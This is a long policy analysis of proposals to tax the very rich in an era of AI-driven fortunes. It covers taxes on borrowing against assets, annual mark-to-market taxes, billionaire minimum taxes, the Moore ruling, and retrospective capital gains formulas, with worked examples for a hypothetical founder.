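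Rich people may also borrow through partnerships they own, which the survey would miss. Even with a generous allowance for this borrowing, the debt of the top 0.1% equals only about 5% of their unrealized gains. Even if new borrowing by the top 1% were five times the estimate, it would equal a quarter of their new unrealized gains.

### If returns were much higher

Suppose the top 1% have $100 of economic income, made up of $60 of taxed income and $40 of new unrealized gains, and take on $2 of new borrowing. If AI tripled the gains and nothing else changed, their economic income would be $180, only a third of it would appear on tax returns, and new borrowing would fall to about 1% of it. Borrowing would still be small, but the finding that most of their income is already taxed would no longer hold.

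Borrowing would probably not stay at $2. It is low mainly because rich households have taxable income to live on. If AI companies reinvest their profits and pay no dividends, and more fortunes resemble the founder's, more owners will have to choose between selling and borrowing. In the survey data that Fox and Liscow use, which stop at 2022, private businesses account for most of the unrealized gains at the top, and their owners borrow little against them. The stock market listings of 2026 have since turned large private holdings into collateral that banks prefer.

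Cheap loans could also increase borrowing, since the founder gains most when her shares grow at 15% and her loan costs 6%. But new borrowing would have to rise thirtyfold to match even half of the tripled gains.

### Taxing the loan

Supporters of a tax on borrowing say the usual objections to taxing unsold gains no longer apply once the owner has cash from a loan. *Taxing "Borrow" in "Buy/Borrow/Die"* (Heath 2024) proposes treating borrowing against appreciated collateral as a realization. Musk's plan to use such a loan toward buying Twitter shows how much an owner could buy this way.

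In June 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, called for an end to the "tax-free lifestyle loan" in *It's time for a national billionaires' tax and a new social compact*. The proposal is part of an agenda he linked to AI, which also includes a public fund with a major stake in the new economy. *Newsom urges a national 'billionaires' tax' while fighting one in California*, an Associated Press report (Cooper, 2026), described this as making such borrowing illegal, but Newsom's text doesn't go that far and doesn't explain how the change would work. Newsom opposed a one-time 5% tax on California's billionaires, which voters rejected in November. Lake notes that the measure would not have addressed borrowing.

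Two detailed bills, both called the ROBINHOOD Act, are before Congress. They will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027 unless they pass first.

#### A loan as a sale

Senator Ruben Gallego's *ROBINHOOD Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) treats a loan as a sale of assets. It applies to people who, for three years in a row, have had income above $100 million or a net worth above $1 billion. Representative Dan Goldman introduced a companion bill in the House, according to the Office of Senator Gallego.

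A covered borrower picks assets with a total gain at least equal to the loan and pays tax as if she had sold them on the last day of the year. On a $10 million loan, the founder would owe about $2.4 million. Her basis then rises by the taxed gain, so she doesn't pay tax on that gain again if she later sells.

For other people, the bill can tax borrowing more heavily than a sale would be taxed. An investor whose shares cost half their present value would have a $5 million gain if he sold $10 million of them. If he borrowed $10 million, he would owe tax on a $10 million gain. The bill has no exemption for mortgages or small loans. As written, it would tax a new loan that only refinances an old one. It also treats a lease of more than five years as a loan for the full value of the property.

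Gallego's bill closes some obvious loopholes by assigning loans taken out by partnerships and similar businesses to their owners, and by treating all of a covered person's existing debt as a new loan made on January 1, 2027. But the three-year test leaves a gap that matters for AI fortunes. Someone whose shares first pass $1 billion in 2027 could borrow untaxed until 2030, and the bill would not tax those loans afterward. The bill also seems not to cover loans to an ordinary corporation that the person controls.

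#### An excise on secured loans

Goldman's earlier bill, from December 2025, is simpler. It would impose a 20% tax on loans backed by capital assets, for individuals with income above $400,000 and couples above $450,000, according to Bloomberg Government's *Levi's Heir in Congress Pushes End to Tax Loophole for Ultrarich*. Home mortgages would be exempt, and BillTrack50 (2025) also lists exemptions for home equity loans, margin loans and some farm loans.

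An excise like this is easy to calculate because nobody has to work out the gain. For the same reason, it can tax someone who has no gain, such as a person who borrows against shares bought last week. An excise also doesn't change the owner's basis, so she would pay twice if she later sold, unless the law gave her a credit. The S Corporation Association, a business lobby, objects in *Wealth Tax Mania Spreads East* (2025) that the bill reaches far beyond the strategy it targets.

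Its income test could miss that target too. A loan is not income, so a billionaire who kept her salary below $400,000 and lived on loans would owe nothing. The exemption for margin loans could be another large gap, depending on how the law defines them. A rich person could also borrow against a house. Lake reports that Paris Hilton, worth an estimated $400 million, took out a $43.75 million mortgage on a $63 million estate.

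#### Fox and Liscow's proposal

Fox and Liscow's *No More Tax-Free Lunch for Billionaires* (2024) contains the most carefully designed proposal to tax borrowing. The tax begins at net assets of $100 million and covers one more percent of a household's borrowing for each additional $1 million in net assets, until it applies in full at $200 million. It includes unsecured loans, because otherwise a rich person could avoid it by borrowing on the basis of her wealth without formally pledging any assets.

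The borrower pays tax on the gain she would have made by selling enough of her oldest major assets to raise the amount of the loan. In one example, Ellison borrows $10 billion, and his oldest $10 billion of stock cost him $1 billion. He pays tax on the $9 billion gain, and his basis in the stock rises by $9 billion. The oldest-first rule stops borrowers from choosing assets with little gain. It also avoids the need to value everything they own, which is why the calculation excludes homes and art.

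Mortgages would count like any other loan, but each household could borrow $1 million over a lifetime, plus $200,000 a year, without tax. Covered taxpayers would have five years to pay the tax on existing debt. After that, they would owe tax only when their total borrowing rose, so refinancing would not be taxed. They could still raise cash by selling assets with a high basis.

### What a tax on loans would collect

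Fox and Liscow estimate that their tax would raise $102 billion over ten years, including $56 billion from existing loans. They assume that Congress also raises the top rate on gains to 44.6%. At current rates, the tax would raise about half as much. They also assume that nobody changes their behavior, which is a strong assumption when about 45% of the money would come from 400 people.

Other estimates are similar. Arnold Ventures' *Imposing an Excise Tax on "Buy-Borrow-Die" Transactions* reports that the Budget Lab at Yale estimates several excise taxes would raise between $102 billion and $147 billion, depending on which loans they covered. An 8% excise tax designed by the Bipartisan Policy Center would raise $100 billion.

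In Citizens Union's *Restoring Fiscal Fairness*, Goldman claims that his 20% tax would raise far more, over $30 billion a year. That would require $150 billion of taxable loans every year, but new borrowing by the top 1% is only $62 billion, and most of their debt is mortgages. His tax would reach some people outside the top 1% by wealth, and it might apply to refinanced loans that the $62 billion leaves out, but his figure still looks too high.

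In *The Rich's Real Tax Trick Isn't 'Buy, Borrow, Die'*, published in June 2026, Fox and Liscow wrote that their analysis had informed the Gallego and Goldman proposal. They still see merit in taxing loans but would put more effort into raising tax rates on the income that rich people already report. They also favor reforming the step-up, which would remove much of the reason to borrow.

Higher capital gains tax rates would not affect the founder while she lived on loans. A tax on loans would apply only to the part of her gain that she borrowed against, so it would collect nothing if she lived on her salary instead. With the loans, even if the tax counted her unpaid interest as new borrowing, it would apply to about $368 million by her death, which is 14% of her shares' value with 5% growth and 2% with 15% growth.

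## Taxing gains every year

Mark-to-market taxation applies to each year's change in an asset's value, whether or not the owner sells, so it covers the founder's whole gain, not just the part she borrows against. Each December 31, she owes tax on her gain as if she had sold her shares at the closing price and bought them back. Her basis then rises to that price, so she never pays twice on the same gain.

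Suppose her company has listed on a stock exchange and her shares are worth $1 billion at the end of the first year. At 23.8% she owes $238 million, and her basis becomes $1 billion. If the shares are worth $1.15 billion a year later, she owes $35.7 million on the $150 million gain.

If gains are taxed every year, an investor can no longer defer tax, so she pays an effective annual rate of 23.8% on each new gain, however fast her shares grow and however long she keeps them. Under present law, her effective annual rate is only 7% if her shares grow by 15% a year for thirty years.

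Lock-in disappears too, because selling no longer adds to her tax. If she sells on January 2, her taxable gain is only what the shares have gained in two days. To justify selling an investment that returns 5%, she now needs a return of just over 5% elsewhere, rather than about 6.2%. Borrowing saves her no tax, and the step-up at death exempts almost no gain.

### The difference from a wealth tax

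A wealth tax applies to everything a person owns, whether or not it has gained value. Under Senator Elizabeth Warren's 2026 bill, a household would pay 2% a year on net worth above $50 million and another 1% on net worth above $1 billion. If the founder's $1 billion of shares kept the same value all year, she would owe $19 million in wealth tax and nothing under mark-to-market taxation. If they fell by half, she would still owe $9 million in wealth tax, while a mark-to-market tax would give her a $500 million loss to deduct.

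When returns are high, a tax on gains takes more than a wealth tax. If her shares grow by 15%, she owes $35.7 million on the gain, compared with $23.5 million under Warren's wealth tax. The two taxes are equal when her shares grow by about 9%. A wealth tax takes the same amount from two people with equal fortunes, even if one earns only a normal return and the other earns a large rent. If AI raises some owners' returns far above everyone else's, a tax on gains will target those returns better.

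Warren's tax would still raise much more, because it applies every year to fortunes built up long ago. Saez and Zucman (2026) estimate that it would collect $6.17 trillion over ten years from about 260,000 families.

### When the price falls again

Suppose an investor's shares rise from $100 to $1,000 in one year and fall to $200 the next. For the first year, he owes 23.8% of the $900 gain, or $214. If he waits until spring to sell shares to cover the tax, they may already be worth less than he owes.

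Over the two years he has gained only $100, on which the tax should be $23.80. To bring his total tax down to that amount, the government has to refund 23.8% of his $800 loss, or about $190. It can pay the refund outright or let him subtract the loss from the earlier year's gain, which has the same result here. If he can only carry the loss forward, as is mostly the case under present law, he has to wait for new gains and may never have enough of them to use the whole loss.

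He could protect himself by selling $214 of shares on December 31 and setting the cash aside. After the crash he would have $157 of shares and no unpaid tax, even without a refund. But an owner of untraded shares usually can't do this, and a founder may not want to.

### Gains that US law already taxes without a sale

Congress already requires mark-to-market taxation in a few narrow cases. Under section 475 of the tax code, securities dealers generally value the securities they hold for customers at the end of each year and pay tax on the change. Section 1256 does the same for regulated futures contracts, which are exchange-traded agreements to buy or sell something later at a price fixed now. Gains on these contracts count as 60% long-term and 40% short-term, and investors can carry losses back three years to offset earlier gains on them.

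These rules show that the IRS can run an annual tax where prices are public. They are a weaker precedent for taxing the founder, who has neither received cash nor decided to sell. Futures exchanges settle gains and losses in cash every day, so an investor with a gain already has the money, and a dealer holds securities to sell them.

### Wyden's tax on traded assets

The most detailed proposal to extend this treatment is Senator Ron Wyden's *Billionaires Income Tax Act* (U.S. Senate, 2025). It would tax gains on traded assets every year. Owners of private companies and real estate would still pay at sale, with an added charge for the delay.

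The tax covers people who had income above $100 million or net assets above $1 billion in each of the previous three years. Senator John Fetterman's office, in *The Billionaires Income Tax* (2025), expects that to be fewer than 1,000 taxpayers. A covered person can leave the tax only after three years below half of both thresholds. *Senator Wyden's Billionaires Income Tax* (2021), the Penn Wharton Budget Model's analysis of an earlier draft, warned that families could split a fortune into several entities worth less than $1 billion each. The lower thresholds for most trusts, $10 million of income or $100 million of assets, partly address this.

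Besides listed shares, traded assets include anything available on an electronic platform that regularly matches buyers and sellers, and anything the Treasury decides it can reasonably value each year. Shares in a large AI company that trade on such a platform could therefore fall under the annual tax before the company lists.

Suppose Congress enacted the bill unchanged, and the founder's shares ended 2026 just above $1 billion and then grew by 15% a year. She would first owe the tax for 2029, when the shares would be worth $1.52 billion. The tax would cover the whole gain since she started the company and come to $362million, which she could pay in five yearly installments of about $72 million. If she sold some of the shares early, part of the remaining balance would be due immediately, and if she died, all of it would be. The three-year test only delays the tax, unlike the same test in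 Gallego's bill on borrowing, because the 2029 tax covers all earlier gains.

The threshold is abrupt, though. A person with slightly less than $1 billion owes nothing on unsold shares, while a person who stays slightly above that amount for three years owes tax on all unrealized gains in traded assets. If the basis is near zero, the tax is almost a quarter of the fortune.

Wyden's bill lets founders who want to keep control treat up to $1 billion of stock in one company as untraded, so that they pay tax on it only when they sell. Under the bill's text, this option is open only to people whose first covered year begins before January 1, 2027, a deadline that Fetterman's office leaves out of its description. The founder would miss the deadline by three years, and nearly everyone who becomes a billionaire during the AI boom would miss it too.

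Investors who lose money can carry the loss back three years, starting with the earliest, but only against gains taxed under the annual tax in those years. This closely follows the rule for futures. The carryback would fully protect the investor whose shares went from $100 to $1,000 to $200. It would protect less after a long rise. If shares gained $100 a year for six years and then lost $600, the owner could use only $300 of the loss immediately, for a refund of $71.40, and would carry the other $300 forward.

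LegisLetter's tracking page for the bill, *S. 2845*, listed no action by May 2026 beyond its referral to the Senate Finance Committee in September 2025. The bill will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027.

### Minimum taxes on fortunes above $100 million

The Biden administration proposed a different design in March 2024, in the U.S. Treasury's *General Explanations of the Administration's Fiscal Year 2025 Revenue Proposals*. People worth more than $100 million would pay at least 25% of their income, counting unrealized gains as income. The yearly calculation is:

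minimum tax = 25% × (taxable income + all unrealized gains) − regular income tax − earlier minimum tax not yet credited

Not counting her salary, the founder would owe 25% of $1 billion in the first year, or $250 million, which she could pay in nine yearly installments of just under $28 million. If her shares then rose to $1.15 billion, she would owe 25% of the larger gain, or $287.5 million, minus the first $250 million. She could spread the remaining $37.5 million over five years. When she sold the shares, she could credit these payments against her capital gains tax.

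The minimum tax phases in, which avoids the jump in Wyden's bill. A person's total liability cannot exceed half of his wealth above $100 million, so someone worth $120 million, all of it unrealized gain, would owe $10 million instead of $30 million. The full tax applies once wealth reaches $200 million.

The installments also soften the effect of a crash. An investor whose shares rose from $100 million to $1 billion in the first year would owe $225 million, but only $25 million would be due immediately. If the shares then fell to $200 million, the Treasury would first cancel unpaid installments and would send cash only if it still owed the investor money.

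Unlike Wyden's annual tax, the minimum tax also counts private shares. However, people with less than a fifth of their wealth in traded assets could choose to leave out their untraded assets and pay a charge later.

Representative Teresa Leger Fernández proposed a similar tax in May 2025 in *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119-3* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025), an amendment to the bill that became that year's tax law. The law passed without it. Her version caps the tax at 40% of wealth above $100 million, so it would apply in full from about $267 million for someone with only unrealized gains. It also counts most assets given away in the previous five years as wealth, which makes it harder to get below the threshold by giving assets away. The rate and cap match those in *Billionaire Minimum Income Tax Act*, Legilist's summary of a bill from the previous Congress. Cooper reports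 that Newsom's June 2026 agenda also includes a minimum tax on people worth more than $100 million.

### Revenue in a boom and in a crash

Congress's Joint Committee on Taxation estimated that an earlier version of Wyden's tax would raise $557 billion from 2022 to 2031, according to the Senate Finance Committee's *Wyden Statement on Billionaires Income Tax Score*. The Penn Wharton Budget Model put it at $507 billion in November 2021. Most of the revenue would come from a one-time tax on gains that built up before the new tax began. In the Joint Committee's estimate, revenue would peak at $92 billion in 2026 and drop to $24 billion in 2028, after the installments end.

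| Proposal | Who pays | Tax | Estimated revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wyden's 2021 draft | Income above $100 million or assets above $1 billion | 23.8% of yearly gains on traded assets | $507 billion to $557 billion, 2022–31 |
| U.S. Treasury | Wealth above $100 million | At least 25% of income, including unrealized gains | $503 billion, 2025–34 |
| Leiserson | Couples with gross assets above $16.5 million | Wage tax rates on all yearly investment gains | About $3 trillion, 2021–30, not counting gains from before the tax |
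| Warren's wealth tax | Net worth above $50 million | 2% of wealth, 3% above $1 billion | $6.17 trillion over ten years from 2026 |

Leiserson chose his rates and thresholds so that the tax would raise $3 trillion. It would cover about 0.8% of households, far more than Wyden's would. Much of the difference in revenue comes from these rates and thresholds rather than from taxing gains every year.

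The estimates for Wyden's tax are also out of date. The country's 905 billionaires were worth $7.8 trillion in September 2025, according to CBS News' *As wealth taxes gain traction, Warren proposes levy on the ultra-rich*. If half of that, $3.9 trillion, was in listed shares, a 23.8% tax on one year's gains would collect $46 billion after a 5% rise in share prices and $139 billion after a 15% rise. Some of this would replace tax the owners would otherwise have paid later.

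Now suppose the shares had grown by 15% a year for three years to reach $3.9 trillion, then fell 40% in an AI crash. The owners would lose $1.56 trillion, and a full refund would cost $371 billion. Under Wyden's rule they could use only $1.34 trillion of the loss immediately, because that is how much they had gained in the previous three years. The refund would be about $318 billion, more than the $270 billion the federal government collected from capital gains in 2025. The same tax would have raised $121 billion the year before, so the budget would be almost $440 billion worse off than in that year.

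The refund would only return tax that the government had collected during the boom. But Congress might have spent the money, and the crash would probably reduce other tax revenue too. The risk is greatest in the first few years because the gains taxed in the opening year include decades of earlier growth, and the limit on refunds is much higher while losses can still be carried back to that year. A cautious Congress would use the opening revenue to pay down debt rather than to fund a permanent program.

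### Effects on investment

Many opponents of taxing unrealized gains expect it to reduce investment. They argue that billionaires would have to sell shares to pay the tax, which would push prices down, and that billionaires would have less money left to invest.

Lower share prices can reduce investment by companies that sell new shares to raise money, as many AI companies do. At $100 a share, a company that needs $10 billion has to issue 100 million shares. At $95 it has to issue about 105 million, so its present owners give up more of the company for the same data center. Some projects that were barely worth doing at the higher price would be dropped. Lower prices also make it more expensive to pay engineers in stock. Some supporters reply that share prices don't matter for investment, because a sale between shareholders takes no cash out of the company. That is a good answer for a company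 that pays for its growth out of profits.

Share prices probably wouldn't fall much if billionaires sold stock to pay the tax. Wyden's tax wouldn't apply to pension funds, endowments, foreign investors or almost all American households, and they could buy what the billionaires sold. If the founder owned 20% of her company, she would have to sell about 1% of its stock to pay her first installment of $72 million. Prices might fall further if several founders of AI companies had to sell at the same time, or if buyers took a founder's sales as a bad sign.

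The tax would also leave the richest people with less to save. At 15% growth, the founder would pay about 3.6% of her wealth each year, and she would otherwise have kept most of that money invested. Total saving need not fall if the government uses the revenue to borrow less, but it would fall if the government spends it on consumption. As with other taxes on capital, a fall in saving would reduce growth more under full automation.

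The Penn Wharton Budget Model points out that if gains were taxed every year, owners of traded shares could move their money to better investments without a tax penalty. It also warns that taxing traded and untraded assets differently could draw the riskiest projects into private companies. Limits on refunds for losses also discourage risk. An investor who loses money in his first year has no earlier gains to set the loss against, so he must wait for tax relief, even though a gain would have been taxed immediately.

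### Founders losing control

A founder who sells shares every year to pay tax gradually loses her stake in the company. Suppose she starts with 20% and is left with 15.2% after paying the tax on her first $1 billion all at once. Her stake then shrinks faster if the company does better. After ten more years it is down to 11.1% if the shares rise by 15% a year, and 13.6% if they rise by 5%.

She would still be richer than before, because at 15% growth her smaller stake would be worth $2.2 billion. Many technology founders also hold shares with extra votes, so they can sell a large part of their ownership and keep control. Others could borrow to pay the tax, though they would still have to repay the loan if the share price fell.

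A gifted founder's loss of control may also hurt investors. Trammell and Patel, who worry about the power that comes with owning capital, would presumably welcome founders having less control. Wyden's $1 billion option is a compromise between these views, and Congress could keep it just by removing the deadline.

### Whether higher rates would be simpler

Noah Smith, an economics blogger, argues that taxing gains every year is unnecessary. In Noahpinion's *Unrealized gains taxes are a pointless hassle*, written during the 2024 presidential campaign, he instead recommends higher income tax rates, higher capital gains rates and an end to the step-up. He points out that after President Clinton raised income taxes in 1993, federal revenue rose from 16.7% to 19.7% of GDP without obvious harm to the economy. The stock market also boomed in those years, so higher rates can't account for all of the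 increase.

Higher income tax rates would work well for taxing surgeons, lawyers and executives with large salaries, but they would raise little from the founder. If she earns $1 million and Congress raises the top rate from 37% to 39.6%, she pays less than $26,000 more. A tax on this year's $300 million gain would cost her $71.4 million, while a higher capital gains rate would cost her nothing as long as she kept her shares.

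The U.S. Treasury estimated revenue for both approaches in 2024. Raising the top income tax rate to 39.6% would bring in $246 billion over ten years. Taxing capital income at wage rates for people with more than $1 million of income, and taxing gains at death, would together bring in $289 billion. The minimum tax would raise $503 billion, nearly as much as the other two combined, from a much smaller group. All three proposals were part of one package, so each might raise a different amount if enacted alone.

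Smith's strongest proposal is to end the step-up, because the government would then tax the founder's whole gain when she died, though she would still benefit from deferring the tax until then. Leiserson argues that higher rates and a tax on gains at death would raise much less revenue than taxing gains every year. They would burden wealthy people only modestly less, he argues, because those people would still bear the costs of postponing tax.

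The case for Smith's approach depends on how much of the top group's income resembles the founder's. If most of it is salary and realized gains, higher rates are easier and good enough. If AI produces many more fortunes in unsold shares, higher rates will miss a growing part of that income. Wamhoff and colleagues include Wyden's bill among their responses to AI for this reason, though they acknowledge that it faces technical and legal challenges.

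### *Moore v. United States*

The main legal challenge is that the Constitution requires Congress to divide any "direct" tax among the states by population. A state with 2% of the population would have to pay 2% of the tax, even if almost no billionaires lived there, so its few rich residents would face very high rates. The Sixteenth Amendment, ratified in 1913, exempts taxes on income from this rule. If unrealized gains are not income under the amendment, a national tax on them could be unworkable.

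In *Moore v. United States*, decided in June 2024, the Supreme Court upheld a tax on undistributed profits without deciding whether the Constitution requires income to be realized before Congress can tax it. Congress had imposed the one-time tax in 2017 on Americans who owned shares in certain foreign companies, based on profits those companies had earned but never paid out. The Moores, a couple who owed the tax, argued that they had no income because they had received nothing. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Declines to Decide Whether Sixteenth Amendment Requires "Realization" to Tax Income* (2024) explains the Court's reasoning that the company had realized income when it earned its profits, and that Congress could attribute that income to the shareholders, as it has long done with partnerships.

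Justice Brett Kavanaugh, writing for five justices, limited the ruling to cases where Congress has not also taxed the company on the same income. He wrote that the ruling does not address taxes on wealth or on appreciation, which is the rise in an asset's value. Wyden's tax and the minimum taxes all tax appreciation.

Four of the nine justices held that the Sixteenth Amendment covers only realized income. Clarence Thomas and Neil Gorsuch dissented on that ground. Amy Coney Barrett, joined by Samuel Alito, voted to uphold the tax, mainly because the Moores had conceded that an older and very similar tax was valid. Ketanji Brown Jackson disputed the realization requirement in a separate opinion. The other four justices in the majority took no position on it, so opponents of an annual tax would have needed only one more vote.

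Supporters can still argue that a strict realization rule could threaten the existing taxes on dealers and futures, and Kavanaugh worried that the Moores' argument could invalidate large parts of the tax code. But the Court could probably spare those taxes, for example by reasoning that futures investors receive cash daily. Crediting minimum tax payments against later capital gains tax might not help their case either, since the founder would owe the payments before she sold anything.

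*Moore* leaves Congress one way to tax the founder before she sells, which is to tax her each year on her share of the company's profits, as if the company were a partnership. The ruling covers this tax only if Congress stops taxing the company on those profits. The tax would also miss most of her gain, because her shares rose in anticipation of profits the company has not yet earned.

If the Court struck down Wyden's tax, the government could have to pay back hundreds of billions of dollars. The Joint Committee estimates that 78% of the tax's ten-year revenue would arrive in the first six years, when a lawsuit might still be under way. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could avoid legal challenges like this by basing future taxes on realization.

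## Taxing at sale with a charge for the delay

A tax collected at sale avoids most of the problems with yearly taxation because the shares have a price, the owner has cash, and even the justices who think that only realized gains are income would accept the tax. The founder's advantage under present law comes from delaying the tax for free, and Congress could cancel it by charging her for the delay when she sells. Economists call this retrospective taxation.

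It also works better when prices crash. The investor whose shares went from $100 to $1,000 and then to $200 would need no refund. If he sold at the end of the second year, he would pay $23.80 in tax on his $100 gain, plus less than $1 of interest.

### Vickrey's running account

The idea goes back to the economist William Vickrey's *Averaging of Income for Income-Tax Purposes* (1939). Vickrey wanted the total tax a person pays over many years, counting interest, to be the same whichever year he reports his income. His method, cumulative averaging, treats past tax payments as deposits that earn interest. Each year the taxpayer adds up all his income since the averaging began, plus the interest on the tax he has paid. He finds the steady yearly income that would have produced the same total, and looks up the total tax on that income over the period, with interest. Then he subtracts the tax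 he has already paid, also with interest, and pays the rest.

In Vickrey's example, a man has taxable income of $9,200 in 1937 and $18,500 in 1938, and the interest rate is 5%. He pays $252 for the first year. A year later that payment is worth $264.60, and the tax on the two years together is $1,204.02, so he owes $939.42. If he had instead put off reporting any of the income until 1938 and invested the $252 at 5%, he would have owed the same $1,204.02 all at once. His investment would have grown to only the $264.60 he would otherwise have been credited, so he would have gained nothing by waiting.

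Vickrey was willing to accept any reasonable value that a taxpayer put on unsold assets, because a mistake would change when the taxpayer paid but not how much. Any differences would even out by the end of the averaging period, which could be the taxpayer's death.

But the steady income is only an average, so it doesn't show when a particular gain arose. To charge exact interest on one asset, the government needs the asset's value in every year. Suppose a share doubles from $100 to $200 over ten years, and the government charges 4% deductible interest on unpaid tax. The owner should pay $31.18 at sale if the whole gain came in the first year but $23.80 if it came in the last, even though the purchase and sale prices are the same.

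### A tax that needs no purchase price

In 1991 the economist Alan Auerbach found a formula that doesn't need the yearly values. Auerbach and Bradford (2001) restate his proof in *Generalized Cash Flow Taxation*. In a simple version of the proof, an owner has held an asset for n years and expects it to earn the riskless interest rate i next year. K(n) is the share of the sale price that she keeps after tax if she sells now.

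For each dollar of value, she can sell, keep K(n), and put it in a bond whose interest the government taxes every year at rate t. Next year she will have K(n) × [1 + i(1 − t)]. Or she can wait and sell next year, which gives her (1 + i) × K(n + 1). She doesn't care which she does if the two are equal:

K(n + 1) = K(n) × [1 + i(1 − t)] / (1 + i)

Someone who buys and sells on the same day should owe nothing, so K(0) is 1. Each further year multiplies her share by the same fraction, and after n years the tax on a sale price of V is:

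tax = V × {1 − ([1 + i(1 − t)] / (1 + i))^n}

With i at 4% and t at 23.8%, the fraction is about 0.991. The tax is 2.7% of the sale price after three years, 8.8% after ten and 24% after thirty.

The result also holds for risky shares. Suppose the founder has held her shares for n years and wants to stay invested for m more, and that her shares and a rival's would each grow by a factor of G in that time. If she keeps her shares, she ends up with V × G × K(n + m). If she switches, she has V × K(n) to invest and ends up with V × K(n) × G × K(m). These are equal, because K(n + m) is K(n) times K(m). If her shares return 15%, she therefore needs just over 15% elsewhere to justify switching, whereas under present law she would need about 17.5% if she planned to sell in ten years.

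Analyzing the choice between a risky share and a bond also requires assuming that share prices adjust until investors value the share's uncertain return as much as the certain return i.

The formula does not use the purchase price. In effect, the government assumes that every asset grew at the riskless rate from the day its owner acquired it, and works backward from the sale price.

### The formula and an AI windfall

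Suppose the founder sells her shares for $1 billion three years after starting her company. At 4% interest, she owes about $27 million under the formula, compared with $238 million under the ordinary tax. An asset worth $1 billion today would have been worth $889 million three years ago if it had earned 4% a year, a gain of $111 million. The $27 million is the tax on that hypothetical gain, with interest, and the other $889 million goes untaxed.

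The formula produces equally odd results for investors who lose money. Someone who pays $1 billion for shares and sells them three years later for $100 million still owes $2.7 million.

Auerbach and Bradford see nothing wrong with this for assets that people buy at market prices. On those assets, a return above or below the riskless rate is the result of a bet. If the government fully refunds losses, investors can undo a tax on such bets by betting more, as the earlier investor did by holding $131 of a share instead of $100. The government gives up nothing of value by not taxing the bets.

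That defense doesn't work for the founder, because nobody sold her the shares for $889 million and she could not have bought ten times as many at the price she paid. Her gain includes rent and a reward for her own work. Rent is the part economists are most willing to tax, so the exemption is a serious flaw for AI fortunes.

*Retrospective Capital Gains Taxation in the Real World* (2009) shows that the formula is still equivalent, before returns are known, to a yearly tax when interest rates vary unpredictably. Once returns are known, however, someone with a huge gain has paid a lower effective rate than under a yearly tax, and someone with a huge loss has paid a higher one, which the paper describes as a fairness problem.

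AI could make the problem worse if it pushed safe interest rates toward zero, as in Maresca's model. At a safe rate of 1%, the founder would owe only $7 million on her $1 billion.

### Adding a tax on luck and rents

Auerbach and Bradford's later version adds a second rate, q, for gains above the riskless return. An owner who sells n years after a fixed reference date keeps (1 − q) × K(n) of the price. When she buys an asset, she deducts the cost at the rate that applies on that day. The new factor, 1 − q, is the same whenever she sells, so it doesn't affect her choice of when to sell.

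The table compares the methods at 4% interest, with q at 23.8% and the purchase date as the reference date. The tax at sale is net of the deduction for the purchase, with interest. A minus sign means the owner gets money back.

| Owner | Ordinary tax | Auerbach's formula | Auerbach and Bradford |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays $100, sells for $148 after ten years (4% a year) | $11 | $13 | $13 |
| Pays $100, sells for $500 after ten years | $95 | $44 | $120 |
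| Pays $100, sells for $50 after ten years | −$12 | $4 | −$17 |
| Founder, sells for $1 billion after three years | $238 million | $27 million | $259 million |

The founder now pays more than under present law because she paid almost nothing for her shares and so has almost nothing to deduct. The owner who earned only the riskless return still pays $13, the same as he would under a yearly tax.

The new version also has practical problems. One asset can merge with another or split into pieces, so Auerbach and Bradford would give each person a single reference date, such as his fortieth birthday, for everything he owns. The tax rate then rises with age, from 30% at forty to 36.7% at sixty and 42.7% at eighty if interest is 2%, the tax on the riskless return is 25% and q is 30%. The government would also bear the same percentage of the cost of every purchase.

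It would have to tax wages at these rising rates too. Otherwise a founder could take a low salary while building up her company and have the reward for her work taxed at a different rate. And because people deduct purchases at one rate and pay tax on sales at another, Congress could not easily change q. Auerbach and Bradford warn that raising a cash-flow tax from 25% to 30% would impose a huge penalty on earlier saving. A legislature that saw AI fortunes growing would be tempted to make such an increase.

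### Spreading the actual gain over the years

Under the other approach, the government taxes the owner's actual gain, estimates when it arose, and charges interest on the tax for each year. Congress has applied this approach since 1986 to Americans who own shares in passive foreign investment companies, mostly foreign funds that earn their income from investments. Under section 1291 of the tax code, an investor who sells at a gain spreads it evenly over the days he held the shares. He pays the top income tax rate on wages for each year's part, plus interest on the earlier years as if he had paid late.

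If that section covered the founder's $1 billion sale, she would owe close to $400 million, assuming 7% interest and excluding the 3.8% surtax. The rules are harsh partly because investors can often avoid them by choosing to pay tax every year.

Wyden's U.S. Senate bill, which would tax billionaires' listed shares every year, has a milder charge for their untraded assets. The owner spreads the gain evenly in the same way, but pays tax at the capital gains rate, plus interest at one percentage point above the federal short-term rate. If any of the gain falls in years before the bill covered her, it counts as gain from her first covered year, so she pays no interest for the earlier years.

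Suppose the founder started her company in January 2024, her shares reached $1 billion at the end of 2026, and they then grew by 15% a year. The company never lists, and she sells at the end of 2036 for $4.05 billion. If the short-term rate is 4%, her charge works out like this:

- Each of the thirteen years gets $311 million of gain.
- Her first covered year is 2029, so it takes the gain for 2024 to 2029, or $1.87 billion. The tax on that is $444 million, and the interest on it by the time she sells is $177 million.
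- The gains for 2030 to 2035 add another $79 million of interest, and 2036 adds none.

The charge comes to about $256 million. With the usual tax of $963 million, she pays 30% of her gain.

Wamhoff and colleagues write that the charge would remove the benefit of deferral, and for ordinary returns it does. An investor covered from the start, whose $100 share grew by 5% a year for ten years, would owe $18.69, slightly more than the $17.55 that would match yearly taxation. But the founder would keep $2.83 billion, compared with $3.08 billion under present law and about $2.47 billion if she had paid tax every year from 2029. The charge removes only about two fifths of her advantage from deferral, because she pays 5% interest on money that earns 15%.

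Part of that 15% is a reward for risk, and a lender who bore none of the risk would not expect a share of that reward. But if her high return comes from market power, she keeps most of the rent that the unpaid tax earned. A higher interest rate would recover more from her, but it would also overcharge everyone who earns a normal return.

### When the gain did not arrive evenly

Spreading the gain evenly over the holding period is a guess, and AI could make it less accurate. Suppose a covered owner has held a private company for twenty years, and it gains $100 million in the last year because of a new AI product. If she sells at once, she has postponed no tax, but at 5% interest she owes a charge of about $15.5 million on top of the ordinary tax of $23.8 million. Another owner makes the same gain in her first year and waits nine more years while the price stays flat. She should pay about $13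 million of interest but owes only $5.9 million, so she still has a reason to wait.

Leiserson would assume a constant percentage return instead. In his example, an asset bought for $1 million and sold for $2 million two years later is treated as growing 41% a year, with a gain of $414,000 in the first year and $586,000 in the second. That is more realistic for most investments, but it works badly when the asset originally cost nearly nothing. If the founder's shares cost her $1,000, a constant return would mean that they more than tripled every year and that 69% of her gain came in 2036, when the true figure is 13%, so she would pay very little interest.

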